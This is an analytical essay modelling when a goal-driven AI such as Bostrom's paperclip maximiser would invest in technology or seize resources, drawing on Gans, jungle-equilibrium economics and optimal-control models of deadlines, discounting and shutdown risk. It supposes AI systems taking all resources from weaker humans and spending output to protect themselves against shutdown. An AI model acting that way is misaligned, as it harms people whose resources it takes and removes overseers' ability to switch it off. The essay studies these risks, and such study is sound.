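# Would a resource-seeking AI invest in its own productive capacity? The choice between using resources and building technology

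## The choice between using resources and building capacity

An agent with a goal and some resources can use them on the goal now, or it can spend part of them on tools and knowledge that will let it achieve more later. Farmers make this choice when they eat or sow their grain, and firms make it when they pay a dividend or build a plant. In AI safety, the question is whether a very capable AI system whose goal has nothing to do with growth or conquest would still put much of the resources it could reach into expanding its own abilities, and whether that would leave anything for anyone else.

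Discussion of the question usually starts from the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Bostrom saw no reason why such an intellect must share human motives. Its only goal might be something arbitrary, such as making as many paperclips as possible, because well-meaning programmers had made a mistake. It would then, he wrote, start turning first the earth and then more and more of space into "paperclip manufacturing facilities". Nobody expects to build this machine, which is part of the reason for using paperclips as the example, according to LessWrong's *paperclip maximizer* entry. Paperclips carry little emotional load, whereas if the example were an AI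 set on curing cancer or winning a war, people would argue about the goal.

In Bostrom's 2003 version, the AI turns the planet's matter into factories, but in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), an AI that manages production in a factory turns the earth and large parts of the universe into paperclips. This small change of wording matters here because an AI that built factories forever and never ran them would fail completely by its own standard, while one that never built any would make far fewer clips than it could have. Bostrom calls the outcome in which building dominates "infrastructure profusion". *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises this as an AI redirecting most resources to infrastructure at humanity's expense.

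Neither passage explains in detail why an AI running a paperclip factory would seek the whole planet. Making clips takes certain metals and machines, so an AI with fixed methods has no use for a forest. The economist Joshua Gans (2018) provides the missing step in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*. The AI could spend resources on learning to make clips from a wider range of materials, and each material it mastered would become useful to it. It therefore has to choose between making clips from the metal it has and first learning to make them from other materials.

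### Clips now or better methods first

Suppose the factory has 100 tonnes of steel wire and each clip weighs one gram, so a tonne of metal makes a million clips. The yard also has a heap of mixed scrap that the machines cannot handle.

Wire that goes straight into clips is *consumption*, meaning resources that the agent spends directly on its final goal. The term comes from economics and doesn't imply enjoyment. Wire that goes into test batches, new furnaces or a sorting line for scrap is *investment*, meaning resources that the agent spends on raising its future productive capacity. *Productive capacity* is how much the agent can produce or extract in a given period with the equipment and technology it has. The AI can raise its capacity without discovering anything, by adding a second bending machine of the same type, or through knowledge alone, by finding a way to waste less wire with the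 machines it already owns.

Now let the AI choose how much wire to spend on making the scrap usable.

| Wire invested (tonnes) | Scrap made usable (tonnes) | Metal available for clips (tonnes) | Clips (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 40 | 130 | 130 |
| 20 | 55 | 135 | 135 |
| 30 | 61 | 131 | 131 |

The first ten tonnes of wire invested open up forty tonnes of scrap, perhaps because some of the heap is nearly clean steel. The next ten open up another fifteen, and the ten after that only six. The *marginal return* is what one more unit of investment adds, and in this example it falls from 4 tonnes of scrap for each tonne of wire to 1.5 and then to 0.6. Each tonne of wire invested could have been made into clips instead, so the AI gains by investing only while the marginal return is above one, and it should stop at twenty tonnes.

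The average return on investment does not show whether investing more would produce more clips. Investing thirty tonnes brings in 61 tonnes of scrap, roughly two for one, and leaves the AI with 31 million more clips than investing nothing. But the last ten of those tonnes reduce the total by four million clips. A large overall gain therefore does not show that an AI would go on investing until nothing remained.

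The ten tonnes also have to cover more than the research. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) describes better technology as, at its simplest, a more efficient way of turning inputs into valued outputs. An agent must weigh that benefit against what it takes to obtain the technology, learn to use it and integrate it with existing methods. He says a superintelligence with no rivals might leave some technology undeveloped, for example because it foresees no use for it or because development would take more resources than the result was worth.

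The paperclips are the AI's *final goal*, which it pursues for its own sake. The scrap process is an *instrumental goal*, which it pursues because it helps to reach the final one. An agent can pursue an instrumental goal without any feeling for it. Bostrom gives the example of tax returns. Most people file them because not filing brings trouble that would get in the way of nearly everything else they want, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to fill in tax forms. Likewise, the factory AI doesn't need to be curious about metallurgy to study scrap, and it would have no reason to continue if the scrap heap disappeared.

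### Clips, technology and power

So far the AI has been able to use its wire to make clips or to develop better methods. It could also use resources to get hold of other people's steel, such as the steel in the surrounding town's cars, bridges and kitchen drawers, whether or not the owners agree. *Power* is the ability to take resources that others hold, as distinct from the ability to use resources well. Using resources to gain power is also an investment, because it brings in more metal later, but unlike a better furnace, it doesn't improve how the AI uses that metal.

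Gans gives the example of an AI that might find a way to convert wood products into metal suitable for clips, which is a research task. Another AI might attack existing buildings and turn them into metal, which is a task of accumulating power. He points out that a paperclip AI starts with the goal of making clips and the ability to learn how, but with no special means of taking things from people or of stopping people from taking things from it. It would have to give something up to acquire power, and since power makes no paperclips by itself, it would have reason to do so only for the resources that power brings in.

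Gans lists new ways of trading among the means by which an AI might appropriate resources, but in his conclusion an AI without power gets all its resources through voluntary trade and makes no human worse off. The conclusion draws the better line between trade and power, because a scrap dealer who sells to the factory at an agreed price has kept control of his scrap. An AI exercises power when the holder has no effective say, whether the AI used force or a deception he could not detect. Mining an unclaimed asteroid requires a great deal of technology but no power over anyone. Bostrom's heading "resource acquisition" covers both the asteroid and a neighbour's car, so his argument that an AI would acquire resources leaves open whose resources they would be.

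There are several reasons to distinguish an AI's technology from its power. The most obvious is that they affect people differently. In *AI and the paperclip problem*, a short account for general readers, Gans (2018) observes that both require resources, but that people have reason to mind an AI gaining the power to take what is theirs and no reason to mind it getting better at its job.

Bostrom's ending, in which the whole planet becomes paperclips, requires an AI that can both overpower every other holder of resources and make paperclips out of any material. An AI with irresistible power but fixed production methods would take all the steel suitable for paperclips and leave the forests, the oceans and most of the rock, because it would have no use for them. If the AI could make paperclips out of anything but couldn't take resources from others, it would be limited to what it already owned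 and whatever it could buy.

The AI's own reasons matter most for forecasting what it would do, though. A second AI built to seize resources might turn against the first and take the resources in its factory, a risk that a process for turning wood into metal doesn't carry. People also resist attempts to take what they hold, while research on scrap meets no resistance. An AI could therefore have excellent reasons both to invest in technology and to avoid seeking power, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the other. For example, watching an AI system write itself better tools reveals something about its investment in technology, but rather little about whether it would take what belongs to others.

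Technology and power are harder to separate in practice than in theory. A torch that can cut up abandoned cars can also cut up cars that have owners, and Bostrom's list of technologies that a superintelligence would probably develop includes advanced weaponry alongside space travel and the elimination of disease. An AI might gain power through research that it began for other reasons. Any argument that an AI would choose technology and refuse power depends partly on how often that would happen.

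Which option gives an agent more power can depend on what the agent wants. Control of a steelworks is worth more than control of a forest to an AI that can use only steel, but the forest might be worth more to an AI whose final goal is to count trees. The ranking hardly matters for an AI that could control both. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that there is at least some truth in the idea that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but that the idea may have little predictive value, because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing a fair amount about its final goals. He finds the idea more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

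### The AI as an optimiser

The table of wire and scrap shows which plan yields the most clips, but predicting whether the AI will follow that plan requires an account of how it chooses. Most writing on this subject models the AI as an *optimiser*, which gives every possible outcome a score, works out where each available plan would lead, and picks the plan with the highest score. When it is unsure where a plan would lead, it averages the scores of the possible outcomes, weighting each by its probability. Economists call choosing the plan with the highest average maximising expected utility. The paperclip AI's score depends only on clips.

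This is a strong assumption. An optimiser gives weight only to what its score includes, so if the score counts only paperclips, the owners of the cars matter only as a source of steel or trouble. An optimiser also never settles for a good enough result. Bostrom imagines one whose entire goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, if it has spare resources and no better use for them, it will count the paperclips again and again and keep acquiring resources for further checks, because each check makes success very slightly more probable.

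The economist Herbert Simon observed that people mostly look for an acceptable option and then move on to the next problem, which he called satisficing. One commenter on *Superintelligence 12* took this as grounds for dropping paperclip maximisers altogether, since no sensibly designed mind would reduce everything it cared about to a single number. Another replied that human minds are the messy product of natural selection, and that engineers who write a mind from scratch could give it a single score if they wished. Both points can be true, since the possibility of building an optimiser leaves open whether the systems people actually build will behave like one.

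The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that many arguments about power-seeking AI assume the optimiser model, which may not be obviously true. He puts more weight on the fact that agents usually have several goals at once. He writes that money would help with many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and the welfare of others. Bostrom made a related concession in 2003 when he argued that a superintelligence would keep its top goal. He limited the argument to systems with a definite goal structure and a clear top goal, and allowed that it need not apply to humans, who may have no identifiable top goal.

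Treating an AI as an optimiser is a useful assumption because it allows exact answers to questions such as how many tonnes to invest. We need evidence to tell whether a given AI system fits that assumption, and the answer could well differ between a program built around an explicit score and a language model that has absorbed many human attitudes from text.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, and later Bostrom, argue that for most final goals, a sufficiently capable agent's best plan is to expand its technology and resources. Gans argues that an AI would refrain from building machines it could not control, because a machine strong enough to seize resources for the AI would also be strong enough to seize the AI's own resources. Thorstad defends the view that having a goal does not imply that an agent will expand, since showing that something would help an agent does not show that the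 agent will pursue it.

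## How much an optimising agent invests, and when it uses up everything

Before making his case for restraint, Gans supposes an AI that no human can resist and works out when it would take everything. The answer depends on whether the last unit of resources is still useful to the AI and how much it takes to make that unit useful. The equations below come from the February 2018 revision of the paper, and the version Gans published in *AI & Society* in 2026 may differ in detail.

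### The jungle economy

Economists usually assume that everyone gains by taking part in a market. Gans explains that this is a poor assumption about a machine that could take what it wants, so he borrows a model in which nobody has to buy anything. *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) describes a society with a fixed stock of goods and a ranking of its members by strength. Everyone knows the ranking, there are no ties, and a stronger member can take anything that a weaker one has. The model is otherwise like the textbook market, except that the ranking replaces the initial list of who owns what.

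An allocation of goods is a *jungle equilibrium* when nobody is able and willing to take something that is unclaimed or held by a weaker person. One way to reach such an allocation is for the strongest person to pick whatever she likes best from the whole stock, the next strongest to pick from the remainder, and so on down the ranking. In one of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, there are as many houses as people, and each person can live in only one. The strongest gets her favourite house, and the weakest gets the one nobody else chose, which is left for him only because the stronger people had no use for a second house.

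In Piccione and Rubinstein's model, every agent can consume only a limited amount. They admit that without this limit the strongest agent would get all the resources, and they justify it by saying that there are physical limits to what people can consume. They accept that people may want unlimited wealth, but for reasons such as status and influence, which they would model differently from basic needs. This justification doesn't apply to a paperclip maximiser, which has no bodily limit on consumption. They also suggest interpreting the limit as how much an agent can protect, and an AI might well have a limit of that kind.

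The jungle equilibrium is efficient in the economist's sense that nobody can gain without someone else losing, but this kind of efficiency doesn't protect humans. An outcome in which an AI held all the world's steel would be efficient, because giving any of it to a human would leave the AI with fewer paperclips.

Gans changes one of the original rules, which lets an agent take from only one weaker agent at a time. *Pareto efficiency in the jungle* (Houba, Luttens and Weikard, 2017) shows how this rule can protect the weak by accident. In its example, a strong agent wants pairs of shoes, but one neighbour has a left shoe and another has a right shoe. Neither shoe is worth taking alone, so the strong agent takes neither. An AI that needed steel from one owner and electricity from another would be in the same position under this rule. Gans follows Houba and colleagues in letting the strong agent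 take from several people at once.

### What the strongest agent takes when its technology is fixed

Gans's economy has many humans, with strengths ranging from 0 to 1, and one AI. Each human begins with some amount of a single all-purpose resource, and the AI begins with none. X is the total amount of the resource, including any that nobody holds, and π(x) is what the AI achieves with x units, such as the number of paperclips it makes. Having more of the resource never makes the AI worse off.

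Gans's Proposition 1 states that the AI ends up with all of X if its strength is above 1, so that it outranks every human, and if the last unit of X would still add to π. He omits the proof as trivial. If the AI held less than X, nobody could stop it from taking the rest, and doing so would raise its output, because the last unit adds to output and no earlier unit reduces it. So no allocation in which the AI holds less than X can be an equilibrium.

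The proposition therefore depends on the same two conditions as Bostrom's ending, that the AI has the power to take everything and a use for all of it. Gans also sets out these conditions in a Digitopoly blog post, *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?* Without the second condition, the conclusion fails. If X is 300 units and the AI's machines can handle only 120, the 121st unit adds no clips, so even an AI of irresistible strength would have no reason to go after the other 180.

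Gans infers that in such a case some resources would remain for humans. He is right that the AI would not want more than it could use, but it might still keep a surplus it already held. Houba and colleagues describe an economy with two units of one good and one unit of another, in which a strong agent can use the goods only in pairs. The strong agent needs one unit of each, but it may keep the spare unit, since it gains nothing by giving it up and the weaker agent, who would like to have it, cannot take it. Houba and colleagues leave open whether the strong agent would hand it over. Similarly, if the AI in Gans's model somehow came to hold 200 units when it could use 120, it would have no reason to return the extra 80.

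A related worry is which resources the AI would leave. In the part of the conclusion to Piccione and Rubinstein that he signed alone, Piccione considers a strong agent that can produce what it wants in several ways. It may choose a mix of inputs that leaves the weaker agent badly off, even when another mix would have served the strong agent equally well. An AI with a limited appetite might likewise run its furnaces on the one fuel that people need for heating, because it would neither gain nor lose by using a different one.

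Proposition 1 also applies to Bostrom's AI that keeps counting its 32 paperclips forever. The AI can always use the last unit of resources for one more check, and the proposition requires only that this unit have some use. If taking resources has no downside, even a tiny benefit from the last unit is enough reason to take all the world's resources.

### Investing until the next unit stops paying

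With fixed technology, most of the world might be protected because the AI's methods are narrow. Gans next lets the AI widen them. It invests θ units of resources in technology that lets it extract r(θ) units in total. (Earlier in his paper, θ stands for the quality of the technology, but from this point on it is an amount of resources.) The AI is still stronger than everyone else, so it invests to make resources usable, not to overcome their owners.

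Gans assumes that r is non-decreasing, meaning that more investment never reduces what the AI can extract. He also assumes that r is concave, which means that each further unit of investment brings in no more than the unit before it did. The AI pays for its technology out of what it extracts, so r(θ) − θ remains for clips. Its problem is:

choose θ to maximise π(r(θ) − θ).

More resources mean more clips, so π is largest where r(θ) − θ is largest, and we can forget about π. A small extra unit of investment brings in r′(θ), which is the marginal return, and costs one unit. The AI gains by investing more as long as r′(θ) is above one and loses once it is below one. The best plan is therefore the θ at which

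r′(θ) = 1.

The factory with its wire and scrap followed the same rule, in steps of ten tonnes.

π drops out because nothing else in the AI's score competes with clips, and it can use its resources only to make clips or improve its technology. An AI that values each clip very highly therefore invests exactly as much as one that barely values them.

The rule also assumes that there is always more to extract. Suppose instead that r(θ) reaches X, the total available, while the marginal return is still above one. Investing more would then bring in nothing and leave fewer resources for clips, so the AI stops at the smallest θ for which r(θ) = X. This is *exhaustion*, the case in which the best plan draws in every available unit, whether for clips or for technology.

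Gans mentions exhaustion as a possibility but gives no test for it. Concavity lets us test for it using the marginal return just before the smallest investment that would extract everything. If that return is above one, the AI extracts everything. If it is below one, the AI invests less and leaves some of the resource unextracted. Economists call this second kind of optimal plan an *interior optimum* because the AI stops before it hits a limit.

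This argument relies heavily on concavity. If returns come in lumps, the AI has to compare whole plans, because marginal returns can mislead it. Suppose research achieves nothing until the AI has used 200 units, when a breakthrough raises extraction from 50 units to 300. The first unit of investment brings in nothing, so an AI that looked only at marginal returns would never begin, even though the breakthrough would leave it with 100 units for clips instead of 50. If the breakthrough required 260 units, it would leave only 40, and the AI would do better not to invest.

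### An example with numbers

Gans gives no numerical example, so this one uses r(θ) = 20√θ, chosen only to keep the arithmetic easy. With this function, the AI must quadruple its investment to double what it extracts. The marginal return is 10/√θ.

| Invested, θ | Extracted, 20√θ | Marginal return | Left for clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 2.00 | 75 |
| 56.25 | 150 | 1.33 | 93.75 |
| 100 | 200 | 1.00 | 100 |
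| 144 | 240 | 0.83 | 96 |
| 225 | 300 | 0.67 | 75 |

Let X be 300. The AI invests 100 units, extracts 200, makes clips from 100 and leaves the last 100 untouched. It could extract those too, and neither scruples nor fear of others stops it, but doing so would take another 125 units of investment and leave it with 25 fewer units for clips.

If X is 150, the AI has extracted everything once it has invested 56.25 units, and its marginal return at that point is still 1.33. It uses the other 93.75 units for clips and leaves nothing for anybody else. An AI with this technology exhausts any world where X is below 200 and leaves a remainder in any larger one. In a world of 1,000 units, it would leave 800.

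How much survives depends heavily on how productive the research is. If we replace the 20 with a general number a, so that r(θ) = a√θ, the AI wants to invest a²/4 and extract a²/2. Extraction grows with the square of a, so modest improvements matter. In the world of 300 units, raising a from 20 to 24.5, an increase of less than a quarter, reduces the share left over from a third to nothing.

If a were 40, the AI would need to invest only 56.25 units to extract all 300, leaving 243.75 for making clips. The AI with a = 20 invested more, 100 units, but extracted less, leaving 100 alone. So we should be careful about inferring how much an AI will take from the size of its research budget. A small budget may mean that research isn't worth much to the AI, or that research is so productive that a little is enough.

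An AI with a limited goal behaves differently. Suppose it can use only 60 units, in a world of 300 with a = 20. It can get them by investing about 13.5 units and extracting about 73.5. Investing 100 units and ending up with 100 would be equally good for it, so the model doesn't determine which plan it chooses. A slight preference for avoiding waste would make it choose the smaller one. In this case π does matter, because it stops rising before the AI runs out of profitable investments.

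The AI invests nothing if the marginal return is one or less from the very first unit. This never happens with the square-root function, because its slope at zero is infinite, so a small enough investment always returns more than it uses. But if human engineers had already put 144 units into the technology before switching the AI on, then r(θ) = 20√(144 + θ). The AI could extract 240 units without investing anything, and the first unit of investment would bring in only 0.83 more, so it would invest nothing. In a world of 300 units, it would leave 60, fewer than the 100 it would have left if it had needed to do all the research itself. If the engineers had put in 225 units, the AI would take all 300 without doing any research.

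### Technology that gets more from each unit

So far research has let the AI use materials that it couldn't use before. Research can also raise the number of clips the AI gets from each unit, for example by wasting less wire. Consider an AI that can already use all of X. If it invests θ, each remaining unit yields θ^β clips, where β (beta) measures how strongly the yield responds to research. Investing one per cent more raises the yield by about β per cent. The AI now chooses θ to maximise

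θ^β × (X − θ).

One more unit of investment raises the yield by the fraction β/θ and reduces the remaining material by the fraction 1/(X − θ). The AI should stop investing when these fractions are equal, which happens when it has invested β/(1 + β) of its resources. If β is 1, it invests half. With 300 units, it puts 150 into research and turns the other 150 into clips. Each of those units yields 150 clips, for a total of 22,500. Investing either 100 or 200 units would give 20,000. The best share to invest is a third when β is one half, and three quarters when β is 3.

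The share invested does not depend on X, so a larger planet would get a proportionally larger research programme. The AI also uses up everything whatever the value of β, because it can turn every unit it doesn't invest into clips. But this result follows from assuming that the AI can reach and use all of X, which is the assumption Gans thought needed explaining. This version therefore explains how an AI would divide a world it already controlled, but it isn't evidence that an AI would consume the world.

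A good deal of research would both make more resources usable and get more out of each unit. A new furnace, for example, might melt scrap that the old one couldn't and also waste less of the metal. If r(θ) = 20√θ as before, and the yield of each unit also rises in proportion to θ, the AI maximises θ × (20√θ − θ). The best investment is now 225 units instead of 100, and the AI extracts 300 units, so the world that previously had 100 units left over now has none.

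Yet the last unit of investment brings in only two thirds of a unit of resources, which would be a waste under Gans's rule. The AI makes it anyway because the same research gets more clips out of every other unit it holds. If the yield responds half as strongly, with β at one half, the dividing line is about 267 units instead of 300, still well above 200. Gans's rule includes only the resources that research brings in, so when research also improves yields, the rule underestimates how much an AI would invest.

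### Conflict, risk and time

In all these examples the AI takes what it likes without using up any resources to do so. Piccione and Rubinstein deliberately left the resources spent on using power out of the jungle, just as textbook models leave out those spent on enforcing property rights. Rubinstein defends this in his own part of the conclusion on the grounds that a stronger agent can persuade a weaker one to hand over his goods without a fight, provided that both know who is stronger. But a newly built AI would have no reputation, so people might sensibly resist it even if they were going to lose, and resistance destroys things.

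Suppose that the AI loses a fifth of the resources it extracts. An extra unit of investment is then worthwhile only if it extracts more than 1.25 units. With r(θ) = 20√θ, the AI invests 64 units instead of 100 and extracts 160 instead of 200. After subtracting the 32 units lost and the 64 invested, it has 64 left for clips. The largest stock of resources it would exhaust falls from 200 to 160. Later in his paper, Gans does have the AI spend resources to acquire power, but not to use it.

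He also follows the original jungle in ruling out coalitions, which may be the assumption that favours the AI most. The AI in Proposition 1 is stronger than each human taken singly, but such an AI could still be weaker than an army or a police force. To apply the proposition to the real world, we would have to read "stronger than every human" as "stronger than every group that humans could form". *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Richter and Rubinstein, 2024), a chapter that closely follows the earlier article, counts rank, seniority, rhetoric and charm as forms of power alongside physical strength. A persuasive AI might therefore keep a coalition from forming, while a well-organised government might hold one together. Piccione expected the stability of coalitions in the jungle to be a subtle issue.

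The example also leaves out risk, since the AI knows exactly what each unit of research will return. If the research instead had an equal chance of yielding 20√θ or nothing, and the AI had a stock of its own to cover the loss if it failed, the average return would be 10√θ. An AI that cared only about the average number of clips would then invest 25 units, a quarter of what it would invest if success were certain. An AI that valued each additional clip less than the one before would be more cautious and invest even less. Under certainty, how much it valued an additional clip would not affect its investment, as long as it placed some value on it.

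The largest omission is time. In the main example the AI invests 100 of the 200 units it extracts, but it can extract those 200 only after it has made the investment. This is not a problem in a model with a single period. In practice, though, the first investment has to come from resources the AI already has, and Gans's AI begins with none. An AI that started with 25 units could build enough technology to extract 100, then spend 75 of those improving the technology until it could extract 200. It would make few or no clips during those two steps.

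What counts as a good return also depends on how long the technology lasts. The rule that the AI should stop investing when one more unit brings in exactly one unit makes sense if the technology works only once, but something like a furnace lasts for years. If investing one unit brings in a fifth of a unit each year, the one-period model would reject it. Yet the AI recovers the full unit after five years, and everything after that is gain, if it is willing to wait.

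## When to build and when to use: the choice over time

An AI that expects to be switched off in four years should not build a furnace that takes five years to return the resources used to build it. If the AI has fifty years, it should probably build the furnace and use it to help build more. To find out when it should stop building, we need a model in which the AI chooses between building and using resources at every moment.

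The model follows one quantity, the AI's productive capacity K, which starts at 1. A capacity of K yields K units of output a year. The AI can turn each unit of output into clips or invest it, and each unit invested adds g units of capacity. If the AI invests everything, its capacity grows continuously at the rate g, reaching e^(gt) after t years. Most of the examples below use g = 0.5. A unit of capacity then takes two units of output to build, and an AI that reinvests everything multiplies its capacity by about 1.65 each year. These numbers are illustrations chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimates from the works cited here of what an AI could do.

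Over time, the AI has to choose a whole schedule instead of the single number, θ, that it chose in the one-period model. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, used the calculus of variations to solve a problem of this kind, which was how much of its income a nation should save. Economists now mostly use a related method called optimal control. Lecture notes on that method from the University of British Columbia (UBC, 2021) open with an economy that divides its output between consumption and investment, which is also the AI's problem.

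### Working backwards from a deadline

Suppose the AI wants to make as many clips as possible by a date T, and an early clip counts as much as a late one. The easiest way to find the best plan is to work backward from T.

Near the end the AI should only make clips, because new capacity would have no time to pay off. If τ years remain and the AI will spend all of them making clips, one more unit of capacity is worth τ units of output. A unit of output invested now buys g units of capacity and so brings in gτ. The same unit made into clips is worth one. Investing is better as long as gτ is above one, which means as long as more than 1/g years remain. The best plan is therefore to

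invest everything until T − 1/g, then put everything into clips.

Before the switch, extra capacity is worth even more than this calculation suggests, because the AI can use what it produces to build more capacity. Counting back from the deadline, the value of a unit of capacity rises by one each year until it reaches 1/g, then grows exponentially at the rate g. Because the value keeps rising, building is better than making clips at every point before the switch. Splitting the output doesn't help either, because at any moment other than the switch itself, the same use is better for every unit the AI has.

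With g = 0.5 and T = 20, the switch comes at year 18. The alternatives show how much the date matters.

| Year of the switch | Capacity reached | Total made into clips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 |
| 10 | 148 | 1,480 |
| 17 | 4,915 | 14,700 |
| 18 | 8,103 | 16,200 |
| 19 | 13,360 | 13,400 |
| 20 | 22,026 | 0 |

An AI that never invests ends up with 20 units, and one that switches from building to using at the right time ends up with about 16,200. Switching a year early or late loses between 9 and 18 per cent, and building for ten years and then using for ten loses more than 90 per cent. Because the AI builds first, an observer in year 15 would find an enormous factory that had never made a clip, and could not tell from its output whether the AI still cared about clips.

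These gains depend on the product of g and T. If g were 0.1, the AI would switch at year 10 and finish with about 27 units, a modest improvement on 20. If g were 0.05, building would take twenty years to make up for the clips not made in the meantime, so the AI would make clips from the first day. Long horizons and fast growth are therefore interchangeable in this model, and an AI with a short horizon and slow growth has no reason to build.

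Ramsey studied a person who has a fixed number of years to live and wants to leave a certain sum to his heirs. If he has long enough to live, he saves at first and later runs down his capital, which Ramsey calls "splashing". He can spend the capital itself, whereas the AI has so far had no way to turn its machines into clips. A paperclip AI would surely think of melting them down. If it could recover all the metal, it would keep building until the last moment and then melt everything, for a total of about 44,000 clips instead of 16,200. If it could recover half, it would switch to making clips one year before the deadline instead of two. So the more of its equipment an AI can convert into the thing it wants, the longer it should build.

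### When there is nothing left to build with

The world may not have enough resources for capacity to reach 8,103 times its starting level. Suppose the available metal, energy or land limits it to 1,000 times. The AI reaches that limit after 13.8 years and spends the remaining 6.2 years making clips, for a total of about 6,180. It stops building because of exhaustion, as in the one-period model. If more resources were available at that point, investing another unit of output would still return about three units.

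A deadline can protect some of the resources. With T = 15, the AI would switch at year 13 with a capacity of about 665 and never reach the limit of 1,000. But the protection is weak when growth is exponential. The AI reaches a limit of 1,000 whenever its horizon is longer than 15.8 years. Reaching a limit of a million takes a horizon of only about 30 years, and a trillion takes 57. At g = 0.05, a tenth of the speed, a trillion takes about 570 years. So anyone relying on a deadline to keep an AI small would have to set it very early or be confident that growth is slow. Whether growth is slow depends partly on whether g stays constant as capacity grows, and real growth would probably slow down before the limit.

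### Impatience and the risk of losing everything

An agent may care less about a clip the later it arrives. With a discount rate of ρ, a clip made t years from now is worth e^(−ρt) of a clip made today. A unit of capacity with τ years of use ahead of it is then worth (1 − e^(−ρτ))/ρ instead of τ. This value never exceeds 1/ρ, however large τ is, so a unit of output invested is never worth more than g/ρ, and the AI never invests if ρ is at least g.

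Below that threshold, discounting has surprisingly little effect. At ρ = 0.02, the AI with twenty years switches 2.04 years before the deadline, compared with two years without discounting. At 0.1, it switches 2.2 years before, and at 0.4 about four years before. Even at 0.49, just short of the threshold, it builds for the first twelve years. Wear on machines changes the switch date in the same way, so wear of 10 per cent a year would also move the switch to 2.2 years before the deadline.

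Whether people should discount the future is an old dispute. Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to give later enjoyments less weight, though he worked out the consequences of doing so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019), economists have tended to favour a positive rate and philosophers a rate of zero. For a paperclip AI the dispute has no ethical side, because the rate is part of its goal. A designer might set ρ high to keep the AI from building, but this works only while ρ exceeds g, and g can change. An AI with ρ = 0.6 and g = 0.5 makes clips from the start. If a discovery doubled the speed of building, raising g to 1, the same AI with the same goal would invest until about a year and a half before its deadline.

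A very impatient AI might not keep its factory, either. In Ramsey's analysis, people who discount the future at more than the rate of interest run down their capital and borrow as much as they can, until they are living at subsistence. An AI that impatient would melt down its own factory first, if it could recover the metal in its machines.

A constant risk of losing everything works like added impatience. If the AI faces a hazard m of permanent shutdown, the probability that it is still running after t years is e^(−mt), and it should weight clips in year t by e^(−(ρ+m)t). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the economist Menahem Yaari (1965) with first extending Ramsey's model to include the risk of extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) uses the same method for human extinction, with a planner acting for humanity who multiplies each year's discount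 factor by the probability that people are still alive. In the paperclip example with g = 0.5 and no other discounting, the hazard would have to reach 0.5, or about a 39 per cent chance of shutdown within the first year, before the AI gave up on building. A hazard of 0.1 brings the switch forward by less than three months.

This treatment assumes that a disaster would spare the clips already made. If it would destroy them too, and only clips that exist at the deadline count, making clips early does not protect them. The risk then reduces the expected total of every plan by the same proportion, so the AI should keep to its original schedule. Ramsey was more worried about the opposite case, in which wars and earthquakes destroy savings and the community has to carry on without them. He thought this was the most serious factor he had left out, and that a low rate of interest could not adequately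 represent it, because such disasters destroy the principal as well as the interest.

The larger assumption is that the AI can't influence the risk, so the risk only makes it more impatient. In the twenty-year example, a hazard of 0.1 reduces the expected total from 16,200 to about 2,440. If the AI could remove the hazard by spending its whole output on protection for the first three years, while still exposed to the risk during that time, its expected total would be about 2,680. It would therefore do slightly better to invest in protection first and delay both clips and growth.

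*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) examines agents with budgets that rise and fall with their rewards. If an agent's budget reaches zero, it stops permanently. An agent with a large budget picks the action with the highest average reward. One with a small budget and a long time ahead tends to play safe, because it would miss all later rewards if it stopped. With a small budget and little time left, an agent takes risks, because it can't lose more than it has.

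One of their examples is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's remaining goodwill. A moderate answer has an average reward of 7, against 4.5 for an extreme answer with a small chance of a very bad outcome. But if only 10 units of goodwill and one exchange remain, the assistant treats any larger loss as a loss of 10. The average then rises to 8 for the moderate answer and 9 for the extreme one, so it gives the extreme answer. The budget in this model doesn't make the agent more productive, so the results don't directly show when an agent would invest. But they suggest that an AI with few resources and a long horizon would want a reserve before it committed everything to growth, and that it would be more willing to risk the factory close to its deadline.

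### Growth without a deadline

If the AI has no deadline, still counts every clip equally within a year, and has a discount rate below g, it has no best plan, because whatever date it chooses to stop building and start making clips, a later one is better. With ρ = 0.02, making clips from the first day and never investing gives a discounted total of 50. Building for ten years and then making clips forever gives about 6,080, and building for twenty years gives about 738,000. But an AI that follows this reasoning at every date builds forever and makes no clips, which is the worst outcome.

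This is the paperclip AI that Bostrom's phrase "infrastructure profusion" might bring to mind. It is better understood as a sign that the model lacks something than as a prediction. A physical limit on capacity is enough to restore a best plan, because once the AI reaches the limit, it has no further reason to wait. A deadline, however distant, is also enough. An actual AI would also need some way to stop comparing dates and choose one, and the mathematics doesn't determine which date that would be.

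An optimiser with an infinite horizon can lack a best plan even when nothing grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a cake that never spoils and is to be shared among infinitely many generations, each of which benefits less from each extra slice. Moving cake from a generation with more to one with less is always an improvement, so the best division would have to be equal. But the only equal division among infinitely many generations gives each of them nothing, which is the worst possible division.

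One response is to give every agent a deadline, but the same entry explains why Ramsey didn't do this for a nation. A planner who stops counting at year T still has to decide how much to leave behind in case the world goes on, and she can't decide that without valuing the years after T. An AI whose goal really does end at T doesn't have this problem. It wouldn't deliberately leave anything behind, and it might melt down a factory's machines even if people expected to use them afterwards.

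### When extra clips matter less

All these agents value the thousandth clip of the year as much as the first. Human consumption is different, because a second dinner is worth less than the first. Economists often describe how quickly the value falls with a number σ, the *curvature* of the goal. When yearly consumption doubles, the value of one more unit falls to a half if σ is 1 and to a quarter if σ is 2. If σ is 0, as for the agents so far, the value doesn't fall.

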